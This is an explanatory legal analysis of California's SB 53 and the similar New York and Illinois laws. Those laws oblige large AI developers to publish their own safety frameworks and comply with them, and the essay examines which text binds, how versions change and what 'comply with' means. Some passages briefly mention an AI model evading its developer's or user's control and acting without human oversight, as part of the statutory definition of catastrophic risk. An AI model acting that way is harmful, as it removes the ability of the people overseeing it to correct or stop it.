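# What it means in law to comply with an AI safety framework the developer wrote itself

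## The laws that make a developer's own safety framework binding

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of very powerful AI models describes how it checks them for dangerous abilities and what it does if it finds any. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. New York's version of the requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's on January 1, 2028. In all three states, the developer writes the framework itself and no official has to approve it, but the state can sue the developer for departing from it.

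### What a framework contains, and where frameworks came from

In most frameworks, the developer identifies a few kinds of severe harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which a model calls for more scrutiny or stronger protection. It then runs assessments, which test its models against those thresholds. For a model that reaches a threshold, the framework lists safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run a copy). The framework also sets out who in the company reads the test results and who may approve a release. Some sentences in these documents read like engineering specifications and others like statements of good intentions, a difference that matters a great deal once a law applies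 to them.

Anthropic published an early and influential safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No statute required these frameworks, and none stopped the developers from rewriting or dropping them later. In the findings that open the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but complained that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information. The state laws therefore make an existing practice compulsory.

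### California: SB 53

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group of experts to outline a policy for frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recounts. Newsom signed the state's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025.

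The framework duties apply to few companies. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found California's and New York's definitions largely identical.

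The kind of danger is narrow too. New York's legislators define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
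- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that talks one person into self-harm is a serious matter, but it is not a catastrophic risk in this sense.

Subdivision (a) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on their websites. "Write" and "publish" concern the document, while "implement" and "comply with" concern the developer's conduct. The duty to follow one's own framework (the adherence duty) comes from the words "comply with".

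The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, from setting thresholds to handling incidents. The law prescribes very little about the content under each topic. A developer has to explain how it defines its thresholds and applies safeguards, but the legislature set no level for the thresholds and made no safeguard compulsory. One of the topics is the use of third parties to assess risks, and the wording does not settle whether a developer could satisfy it by writing that it uses none.

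A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may make the change before publishing, and Section 22757.12 does not give any official the job of accepting or rejecting the justification.

Alongside the framework comes a second document, the transparency report, due before or at the moment a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must give basic facts there, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

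- the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took "to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework".

Developers may put all this in a system card, the report on testing and safeguards that many of them already publish with a model. The last item mentions a framework's "requirements", so the legislators evidently expected the document to contain some, even though subdivision (a) calls only for a description of the developer's approach.

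The public can read less about models that a company uses only in-house. A large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

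Subdivision (e) prohibits materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about the catastrophic risk that their models pose or how they manage it. It also bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with" its framework. A statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances is exempt.

The false-statement duty and the adherence duty overlap, but a company can breach either one alone. Suppose a framework promises an outside biosecurity test before every release, and the developer skips the test. It has failed to comply with its framework, whatever it says about the test. If its system card reports that the test took place, it has probably made a false statement as well. A developer that runs every test it promised but publicly plays down an alarming result may have complied with its framework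 and still misled the public.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Section 22757.12 as enacted requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but it does not require audits.

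California does not appear to have changed SB 53 in its 2026 session, although one headline could suggest otherwise. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced a batch of AI bills on September 30 that strengthened laws including the California AI Transparency Act. That act helps people identify AI-generated material and is separate from SB 53, which has a similar official name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

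The bills closest to SB 53 this session were two on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counted among the most discussed of the year. Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9. It directs a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), adds a chapter to the Government Code and does not amend section 22757.12. It also states that no developer has to hire such an organization, and the Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029.

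The official digest at the top of SB 813 summarizes SB 53 as a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, omitting the words "comply with." A digest is only a summary and cannot amend the code, so developers must still comply with their frameworks. But anyone who learned about SB 53 from the digest would miss that duty, which is what makes the law unusual.

### New York: the RAISE Act

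New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would then amend it to bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deployment.

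That deletion matters for the adherence duty. The ban on unreasonable risk would have required a court to judge the model's danger for itself, against a standard set by the legislature. Without the ban, New York's act, like California's, contains no rule about how safe a model must be, and the only safety standard with any detail is the one the developer writes.

The amendments became law in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The codified article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

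New York's section 1421 uses the same verbs as California's law, so a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The rules on yearly review, publishing changes within 30 days, transparency reports and false statements also match California's in substance. But New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the ten topics, while California requires one that "describes how" the developer "approaches" them.

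"In detail" probably has some legal force. It gives New York's attorney general an argument, less plainly available under California's text, that a developer with a thin or evasive framework has failed its duty to write one. A developer that writes in detail will also usually have given itself more to comply with. "Handles" sounds a little closer to actual practice than "approaches" does, but that verb alone would be a weak basis for a case.

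New York's officials also have somewhat more authority than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the department can make rules directly, including on further reporting or publication. A developer that wants to report on internal-use risks less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to communicate a reasonable schedule in writing. But the New York act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and SB 53 has no such limit.

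The penalties clause, which the attorney general enforces, includes among its violations that a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It lists this separately from failing to publish a document and making a false statement, so a developer charged with non-compliance cannot defend itself by showing that it published every document and made no false statements.

### Illinois: the same verbs and an outside auditor

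Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Its adherence clause uses the same four verbs. Like California's law, the act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, without the words "in detail". The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the adherence clause begins on January 1, 2028. Illinois also adds a check that California dropped, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Each year a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it, who reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section and describes any material deviations. The adherence clause is in that section, so the audit covers whether the developer followed its own framework.

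### A rule written by the party it binds

Legislators had a reason to let developers write their own frameworks: a developer can add new tests and drop old ones without waiting for a new bill, and its engineers know the models better than a legislative committee does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the place to start, on the ground that the technology moves too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

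A legislature ordinarily writes the rule that it penalizes people for breaking, but here it left most of the rule to the company that has to obey it. For example, one developer might write that it will commission an outside biosecurity test before every release, while another with an equally capable model writes that it will consider outside testing where it judges this useful. If both consider a test, decide against it and release their models at the same risk to everyone else, then on a plain reading only the first has broken the law in California. The first can avoid this next time by rewriting its commitment, provided it publishes the new version and a reason for the change within 30 days.

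## Which document is the framework, and which version binds

A large AI developer usually has several texts about how it handles dangerous models, including a safety policy, system cards, blog posts, internal procedures and sometimes a document written specially for SB 53. The adherence duty applies only to the frontier AI framework, so anyone who accuses a developer of breaking that duty must first show that the broken promise is part of the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) described what counts as a violation of a company's own framework as "legally unclear", and some of the uncertainty is about which text counts as the framework.

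### What makes a document the framework

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as documented technical and organizational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12 creates no register of frameworks and no form for designating one, so in practice a developer designates a document by publishing it as its SB 53 framework.

Unlike a framework, a system card covers one model, and the statute treats it as a place to summarize what the developer did under its framework. The adherence duty probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in a system card or blog post, though developers have also used system cards to explain what they think their frameworks mean. The duty doesn't cover internal procedures either, unless the framework commits the developer to following them.

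The false-statement duty is wider, since it applies wherever a statement appears, including on a blog. But a promise about the future is harder to call false than a claim about a test already run. In January a company may sincerely promise to run a test, then drop the plan in June. If the promise was in the framework, dropping it without amending the framework breaches the adherence duty, but if it was only in a blog post, dropping it may not breach SB 53.

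### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has made this distinction more openly than other developers. On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with the law. Anthropic said the FCF would be its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary.

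Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, keeps to that division. A footnote gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has the same footnote.

The two documents differ on what Anthropic will do about a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it "will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", a set of safeguards that includes filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", controls on which users are exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. Anthropic added that the specifics may change but that it will keep the measures at least as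 robust. A lawyer could apply this wording because it sets the existing protections as a minimum.

Anthropic says the FCF lays out tiers for evaluating what its models can do and explains its "approach to mitigations". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, calls the FCF "significantly thinner" than the RSP and says the FCF attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. If that is right, Anthropic could weaken its filters below their original level and break its commitment in the RSP without breaching California's adherence duty.

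Anthropic says it has two documents because the RSP should reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic added that it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most central measures rather than expand it to meet every obligation.

This argument has some merit. The FCF covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from RSP 3.0, along with references to cyber operations. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so RSP 3.0 would have been a poor statutory framework by itself. That explains why Anthropic needed a document that covered more risks, but not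 why it didn't copy the ASL-3 promise into the FCF as well.

A court would probably accept Anthropic's choice of which document is its frontier AI framework, because the statute requires "a" framework that covers all ten topics and Anthropic has publicly identified the one it means. The attorney general could argue that the RSP is a framework too. The functional definition gives that argument some support, since the RSP is a documented way of managing catastrophic risk. If a designated document were too empty to cover the topics, the more natural charge would be that the developer had failed to write a framework.

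The designation soon mattered, because Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place when it issued RSP 3.0. Williams and Freund noted that this commitment already had an escape clause for when competitors did not match it. Because the RSP was voluntary, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change, though Anthropic published its reasons anyway. If the RSP had been the statutory framework, Anthropic could still have dropped the commitment, but the commitment would have been legally binding from January 1 until the change.

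Other developers have published safety policies that could serve as their frameworks. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR was surveying safety policies in general and did not record which document each company had designated under SB 53, so any of the four could have a separate compliance document, as Anthropic does.

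### Which version applies

Even when everyone agrees which document is the framework, its text may change. Anthropic's public history of the RSP shows that four versions, 3.0 to 3.3, took effect between late February and late May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. By version 3.4, the model had to be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require. A model could plausibly meet the first description and not the second. If the RSP were binding, the outcome of a case could depend on whether Anthropic had to judge the model before or after May 26, when version 3.3 took effect.

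SB 53 lets a developer publish a material modification up to 30 days after making it, and this leaves a gap. Suppose that a developer's framework changes as follows:

- **March 1:** the developer publishes a framework that promises an outside biosecurity test before every release.
- **June 1:** its executives approve a new text, under which the company will only consider outside testing.
- **June 15:** it releases a new model without an outside test.
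- **June 29:** it publishes the new text with a justification, 28 days after the change.

The developer met the publication deadline. Whether it complied with its framework on June 15 depends on which text was its framework that day, and section 22757.12 does not settle this.

The developer would argue that the June text binds. The Legislature gave companies 30 days after modifying a framework to publish the change, so it must have expected a modified framework to exist before the public could read it. On this view, the March text stopped being the company's framework on June 1.

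The attorney general would argue for the March text, and probably has the better case. The statute requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, and on June 15 the March text was the only one that anyone outside the company could read. The 30-day clause can be read as excusing only a delay in publication. The developer's reading would also make the duty very easy to escape, because a company that skipped a test could claim afterwards that its executives had changed the rule the day before, and outsiders could not check this without the company's internal records. Still, a judge who read the words "makes a material modification" literally could decide for the developer.

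The false-statement duty narrows the gap somewhat. By June 15 the company also had to publish a transparency report on the new model. If it wrote there that it had followed its framework while its website still promised an outside test, readers would conclude that the test had taken place. The company could avoid both problems by publishing the new text before the release. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic commits to publishing each new version on or before its effective date and logging the differences, which is stricter than the statute. But that commitment concerns changes to the RSP, which is voluntary.

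If the executives had approved the new text on June 20, after the release, the March text would clearly apply. Nothing in the section makes a modification retroactive, and courts are often wary of applying one-sided contract changes to past events. In 2024, before the law existed, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed, and it extended the interval to six months in the next version. Under the adherence duty, such an amendment would allow more time for the next round but would not excuse the late one.

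Developers must also decide which changes are "material", a word that section 22757.12 does not define. In May 2025, Anthropic described version 2.2 of the RSP as a minor revision. That version amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The footnote had previously excluded only those working for a state. The edit was small, but it removed a class of attackers from a standard that Anthropic began applying later that month, so a regulator could reasonably call it material. By contrast, version 3.1 mostly specified which of two readings Anthropic had intended for its threshold on automated AI research. That looks more like a clarification, unless the company had been applying the other reading.

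### Redacted text and cited documents

Suppose a framework commits the developer to letting less than a certain percentage of dangerous requests past its filters, and the developer redacts that percentage from the published version. The percentage probably still binds the developer. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text, so a redaction seems to hide part of the framework from the public without removing it. A redaction differs from the unpublished amendment in the June example because readers can see that something is missing, and the retained copy shows what it was.

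Cited documents are harder, since the section has no rule for them. Under the ASL-3 promise in the RSP, for example, a court could not decide whether today's filters are "at least as robust" as the initial Constitutional Classifiers without another document describing those classifiers. In contract cases, courts generally treat a cited document as part of the contract if the reference is clear and the other side can easily find the document. A court might borrow that approach here. A named security standard would then become part of the framework if the developer committed to applying its controls, but a document linked as background reading would not.

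A framework may cite an unpublished internal standard. If the standard is part of the framework, the developer has to publish it or justify redacting it. If it is not, the framework may describe too little about the topic the standard covers. A cited document may also carry its own disclaimers. The RSP requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for improving its safeguards, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Citing the roadmap in a statutory framework would not obviously make them commitments.

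### The incentive to write less

A firm promise creates much more legal risk in the framework than in a voluntary policy, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to keep the framework vague. Gallagher expects other companies to follow Anthropic's example. He doubts that auditing would help, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with a document it designed "to be easy to pass". Gallagher is inferring Anthropic's motive, but the incentive to be vague exists either way.

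The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argued that a company could write in effect that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and that it could drop any commitment just by publishing an updated policy. The first claim is a little too strong. A document with no protocols for assessing or mitigating risk would hardly meet the statutory definition of a framework, and the ten topics force a developer to address matters it might prefer to leave out. But a vague paragraph on each topic might be enough in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

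Supporters of the law can also point to the public justification a developer must give for changing its framework. Anthropic argued that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The requirement does make it harder to drop commitments in the framework, even though nobody has to approve the justification. It doesn't protect commitments that a developer never put there, such as Anthropic's pause commitment.

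Reputation protects some voluntary commitments. Williams and Freund reported that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after RSP 3.0, and that their own first reaction was rather negative, though they came to see the update more favorably. But these people were reacting to changes in a voluntary policy they had been following for years. Such public attention gives a company a reason to keep its voluntary policy strong, but much less reason to strengthen a compliance document that few people read.

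So far, developers have not reduced their frameworks to almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. These are among the provisions a court could most easily enforce, so their absence is roughly what we would expect if developers were avoiding enforceable commitments, though it could also reflect how immature the science is.

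There is also a safety argument against putting too much into binding text. Gallagher recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on RSP 3.0, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Legal penalties would add to that pressure. The argument is strongest against promises to stop work when a model reaches some level of ability, and much weaker against a promise to run a particular test and publish the result, because a developer can keep that promise whatever the result is.

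## What "comply with" requires beyond writing and publishing

California's legislators did not define "comply with" in SB 53, so it is unclear how strictly a developer must keep a firm promise in its framework. For example, a developer that promised to finish a test by June 30 but finished on July 2 may or may not have broken the law. The bill's supporters described the duty in ways that are hard to reconcile.

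### Four verbs

Suppose that a framework promises an outside biosecurity test before every release. The four verbs in the statute then separate four kinds of failure:

- A developer whose engineers share an informal understanding about testing, with no document, has not *written* a framework.
- A developer that keeps the document on its internal network has written a framework but not *published* it.
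- A developer that posts the document, but never gives anyone the job or the money to hire a tester, has published it but not *implemented* it.
- A developer that hires a tester and sets up a release procedure, then ships one model a week before the tester finishes, has implemented the framework but not *complied with* it.

The distinction between "implement" and "comply with" is the least clear, since to implement a policy can simply mean to carry it out. If it means that here, "comply with" adds little. But courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, and in subdivision (e) of section 22757.12 the California Legislature referred to a developer's "implementation of, or compliance with" its framework, which suggests that a developer could do one without the other. A natural reading is that a developer implements a framework by setting up the procedures to carry it out, and complies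 with it by doing what it promised on each occasion.

The distinction between implementing a framework and complying with it matters less for penalties. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a developer for failing to comply with its framework, but not expressly for failing to implement it. However, a framework must cover the internal governance that ensures its implementation, so a developer with no such governance has probably failed to comply with that part of its framework.

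### Four readings of "comply with"

On the strictest reading, a developer breaks the law whenever it departs from something it committed to, however small the departure and whatever the reason, because publishing a commitment turns it into a legal rule for the company that wrote it. The best support for this reading is that the legislators limited other provisions but put no such limit on "comply with". They banned only "materially" false statements, required publication only of a "material modification", and excused statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty section doesn't limit "comply with" either, and it lists failing to comply as a separate ground from making a false statement.

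The best objection is that a framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" its topics, and a description is not obviously a command. If a restaurant states on its website that its cooks check the refrigerators every hour, most readers would take that as a description of how the kitchen runs, and few would say the restaurant broke a rule if a cook missed one check.

However, "describes" and "approaches" concern what the document must contain, while "comply with" concerns what the developer must do afterwards. The California Legislature also defined a framework as a set of "protocols", which people can follow or break. The objection therefore limits what exact conformity can require, but doesn't rule it out. A framework will include sentences that explain the company's reasoning or the state of the science, and nobody can comply with those, so exact conformity has to mean keeping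 every commitment. When a sentence is vague, it may be hard to say whether it makes a commitment at all. The objection is slightly weaker under the New York State Assembly's more demanding wording.

A more forgiving reading requires only substantial compliance, so a developer satisfies the law if it does what matters in the framework and misses only details. The premise is that legislators wanted companies to manage catastrophic risk and inform the public, and did not care about departures from the framework that affect neither. California courts have sometimes accepted substantial compliance with a statute when a party achieved everything essential to the statute's purpose.

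The best textual support for the view that trivial departures don't breach the duty to comply comes from the rule on amendments. A developer has to publish a change to its framework only if the change is material, so it could apparently change a trivial detail without telling anyone. It would be odd if it risked a penalty of up to $1 million for departing from that detail without changing it first.

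One objection to reading "comply with" as substantial compliance is that legislators knew how to ask for that standard explicitly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, contains a draft in which auditors would have reported whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its safety protocol. Illinois's legislators used the same phrase for their auditors but wrote the developer's duty simply as "comply with". The objection is good but not conclusive, because California's drafters dropped the phrase along with the whole audit requirement and may never have rejected it as a standard.

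Reasonable good-faith adherence means that a developer complies if it honestly and sensibly tries to follow its framework, even if it sometimes fails. The premise is that the science of testing models is immature and plans will go wrong. Supporters of this reading can point to the word "approaches", since a person can follow an approach without getting every step right. They can also cite the legislative finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But in the same sentence, the legislators contrasted this with their own intent to create more transparency. The finding therefore sounds more like an admission of what the act leaves to developers than a standard for judging them.

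The good-faith exemption in subdivision (e) is the more serious problem for this reading. It begins "This subdivision does not apply to a statement", so it covers only statements. A court that read good faith into "comply with" would be adding a defense that the legislators wrote for the duty in subdivision (e) and left out of the duty to comply.

The loosest reading of "comply with" requires only honesty, or "do what you say or change what you say". It treats SB 53 as a transparency law, as the law's official name indicates, and holds that departing from a framework is wrong only because it makes the published account untrue. The stated intent to create transparency supports this reading, as does the developer's freedom to amend its framework at any time.

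The slogan combines two different rules. In its strong form, a developer must follow its framework until it amends it. This hardly conflicts with the stricter readings, since all of them let a developer amend its framework and then follow the new text. In its weak form, a developer may depart from the framework as long as it misleads nobody, for example if it admits in a system card that it skipped a promised test. Under the weak form, "comply with" would have almost no effect. If the adherence duty only bans dishonesty, it either repeats the false-statement duty or bans the same statements without the good-faith exemption. Neither would explain why the penalty section lists the two violations separately.

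### What the legislators thought the clause did

Courts often look at committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and usually give them more weight than one legislator's remarks. The analyses of SB 53 need careful reading because parts describe versions of the bill that legislators had already changed.

The July draft required developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety and security protocol, the bill's earlier name for a framework. The duty did not yet include the words "comply with", but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted auditors to check compliance with the protocol, so it may have assumed that "implement" already obliged developers to follow what they wrote.

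The new words "comply with" appear in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 version. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill on July 17 and next on September 2, so the legislators probably added the words on September 2. A second floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) on the September 5 version, lists thirteen recent changes, including the end of the audits and the new good-faith exemption for statements, but not the addition of "comply with". Perhaps the staff thought the words only confirmed what "implement" meant. Even so, the list shows that the legislators considered good faith in the same few weeks and chose to protect only statements.

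The September documents support both a strict and a loose reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11, calls the bill "very light-touch" and says it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this would require only that developers be honest. But the analysis later lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the grounds for a penalty.

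Supporters of SB 53 described it both as a transparency measure and as a way to hold companies to their safety promises. At an Assembly committee hearing, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that it "is about transparency" and asked companies to "ensure that they have protocols in place" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that many companies had already promised basic safety testing, and that SB 53 would be the first law to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which the sponsors described a requirement to "write, publish, and follow" protocols, but also said that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using".

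These statements conflict less than they seem to. Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. When supporters of SB 53 stressed transparency, they were mostly reassuring people that the state would not set the safety standard this time. A law can let a company set its own standard and still require the company to meet it. The sponsors draw this contrast in their letter, where the sentence about transparency begins by denying that the bill would "prescribe specific technical standards". Anthropic also wrote, in a letter of support that the committee reproduced in September, that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties".

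The history is good evidence against the reading that requires only honesty, at least in its weak form. It helps much less in choosing among the other three readings, because nobody in these documents discussed how closely a developer had to comply. Exact conformity to the framework's commitments has the best support in the text, and substantial compliance is the most plausible alternative.

### Fault and trivial lapses

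Under strict liability, a company is liable for a breach even if it took care and did not know about the breach. Section 22757.15 contains no word such as "knowingly", "willfully" or "negligently". When a civil regulatory statute lacks such a word, courts often read it as imposing strict liability, particularly if its aim is public safety.

The earlier drafts point the same way. One version left the penalty amounts blank but allowed for a separate maximum when a violation was "willful or reckless". The July amendments replaced this with three levels:

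- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe;
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing violation with one;
- up to $1 million for a knowing violation that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for a repeat.

In both versions, a developer could break the law without knowing it, and its state of mind affected only the size of the penalty. The final act sets a single maximum of $1 million and makes the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation". A court might well treat a deliberate breach as more severe, but the state does not appear to have to prove fault to establish a violation.

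A developer can easily avoid strict liability through the wording of its framework. If it promises "reasonable steps" to monitor a model, the state has to show that its steps were unreasonable. If it promises that monitoring will run continuously, an hour's outage is a breach even when nobody was to blame. Because the developer chooses the wording, penalizing it when one engineer forgets to run a script is less unfair than it may seem, but strict liability also gives developers another reason to write soft commitments.

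The July draft dealt with trivial lapses through a right to cure. A developer would have faced no penalty for a first violation that was unknowing and harmless if it fixed the problem within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. It could have cured a late document by publishing it. The drafters therefore still counted a late document as a violation, though one the state could forgive.

By September the bill no longer included a right to cure, and three trade groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained in a letter that it "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to cure, and for enforcement to focus on "material failures to comply". Evidently they read the bill as covering immaterial failures too. LegiScan records no amendment between September 5 and the final votes on September 12 and 13, so the groups got neither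 change. The lack of an amendment is only modest evidence of what the legislators intended, because the letter was about late reports as well as violations of frameworks, and legislators leave bills alone for many reasons in the last days before a vote.

A court could still deal with a trivial departure from the framework in two ways. It could find a violation and impose a tiny penalty, since the legislators set a maximum but no minimum. Or it could find no violation, relying on the old maxim, which is part of California's Civil Code, that the law disregards trifles. The choice would matter more in New York, where even a trivial first violation would raise the maximum penalty for later ones from $1 million to $3 million.

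### An evaluation two days late

Suppose a framework commits a developer to finishing a cyberattack evaluation by June 30, and the developer finishes it on July 2. The results are reassuring, the developer released nothing in the meantime, and nobody was harmed. Anthropic had a similar delay in 2024.

| Reading | Did the developer comply? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conformity | No, though the penalty should be very small | Moving the date in the framework before June 30 |
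| Substantial compliance | Yes, because the evaluation came before any decision that depended on it | Releasing the model on July 1 |
| Reasonable good-faith adherence | Yes, if the cause was something like a server failure at the testing contractor | Managers having moved the testers to a product launch |
| Honesty alone (weak form) | Yes | A system card stating that the evaluation finished on schedule |

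The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over this delay under any of the four readings. The choice of reading matters more when the lapse is larger and the developer has a better excuse. For example, a framework might promise twelve tests before each release, and the developer might skip one because its scientists reasonably believe that a newer test covers the same danger, and say so in the system card.

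Good-faith adherence would excuse this, as would the weak form of honesty alone. Under substantial compliance, the court would have to decide whether the newer test covered the same danger, probably after hearing from rival experts. Under exact conformity, it would only have to decide whether the developer ran the twelve tests it had promised. The developer would lose, although it could have avoided the violation by amending its framework before the release.

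## Firm commitments, judgment calls and reserved discretion

A promise to run twelve tests is easy to judge because anyone with the records can count the tests. Most sentences in current frameworks are looser. To find out how far a sentence binds the developer, it helps to ask what act or omission by the developer would breach it.

Two developers have written documents specifically for SB 53 that show the range of approaches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF), published on May 28, 2026, is the company's designated framework under the California law. OpenAI also kept its older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so it now has two documents, as Anthropic does. xAI, which develops the Grok models, wrote its first SB 53 framework in December 2025 and replaced it with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30.

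### Fixed rules

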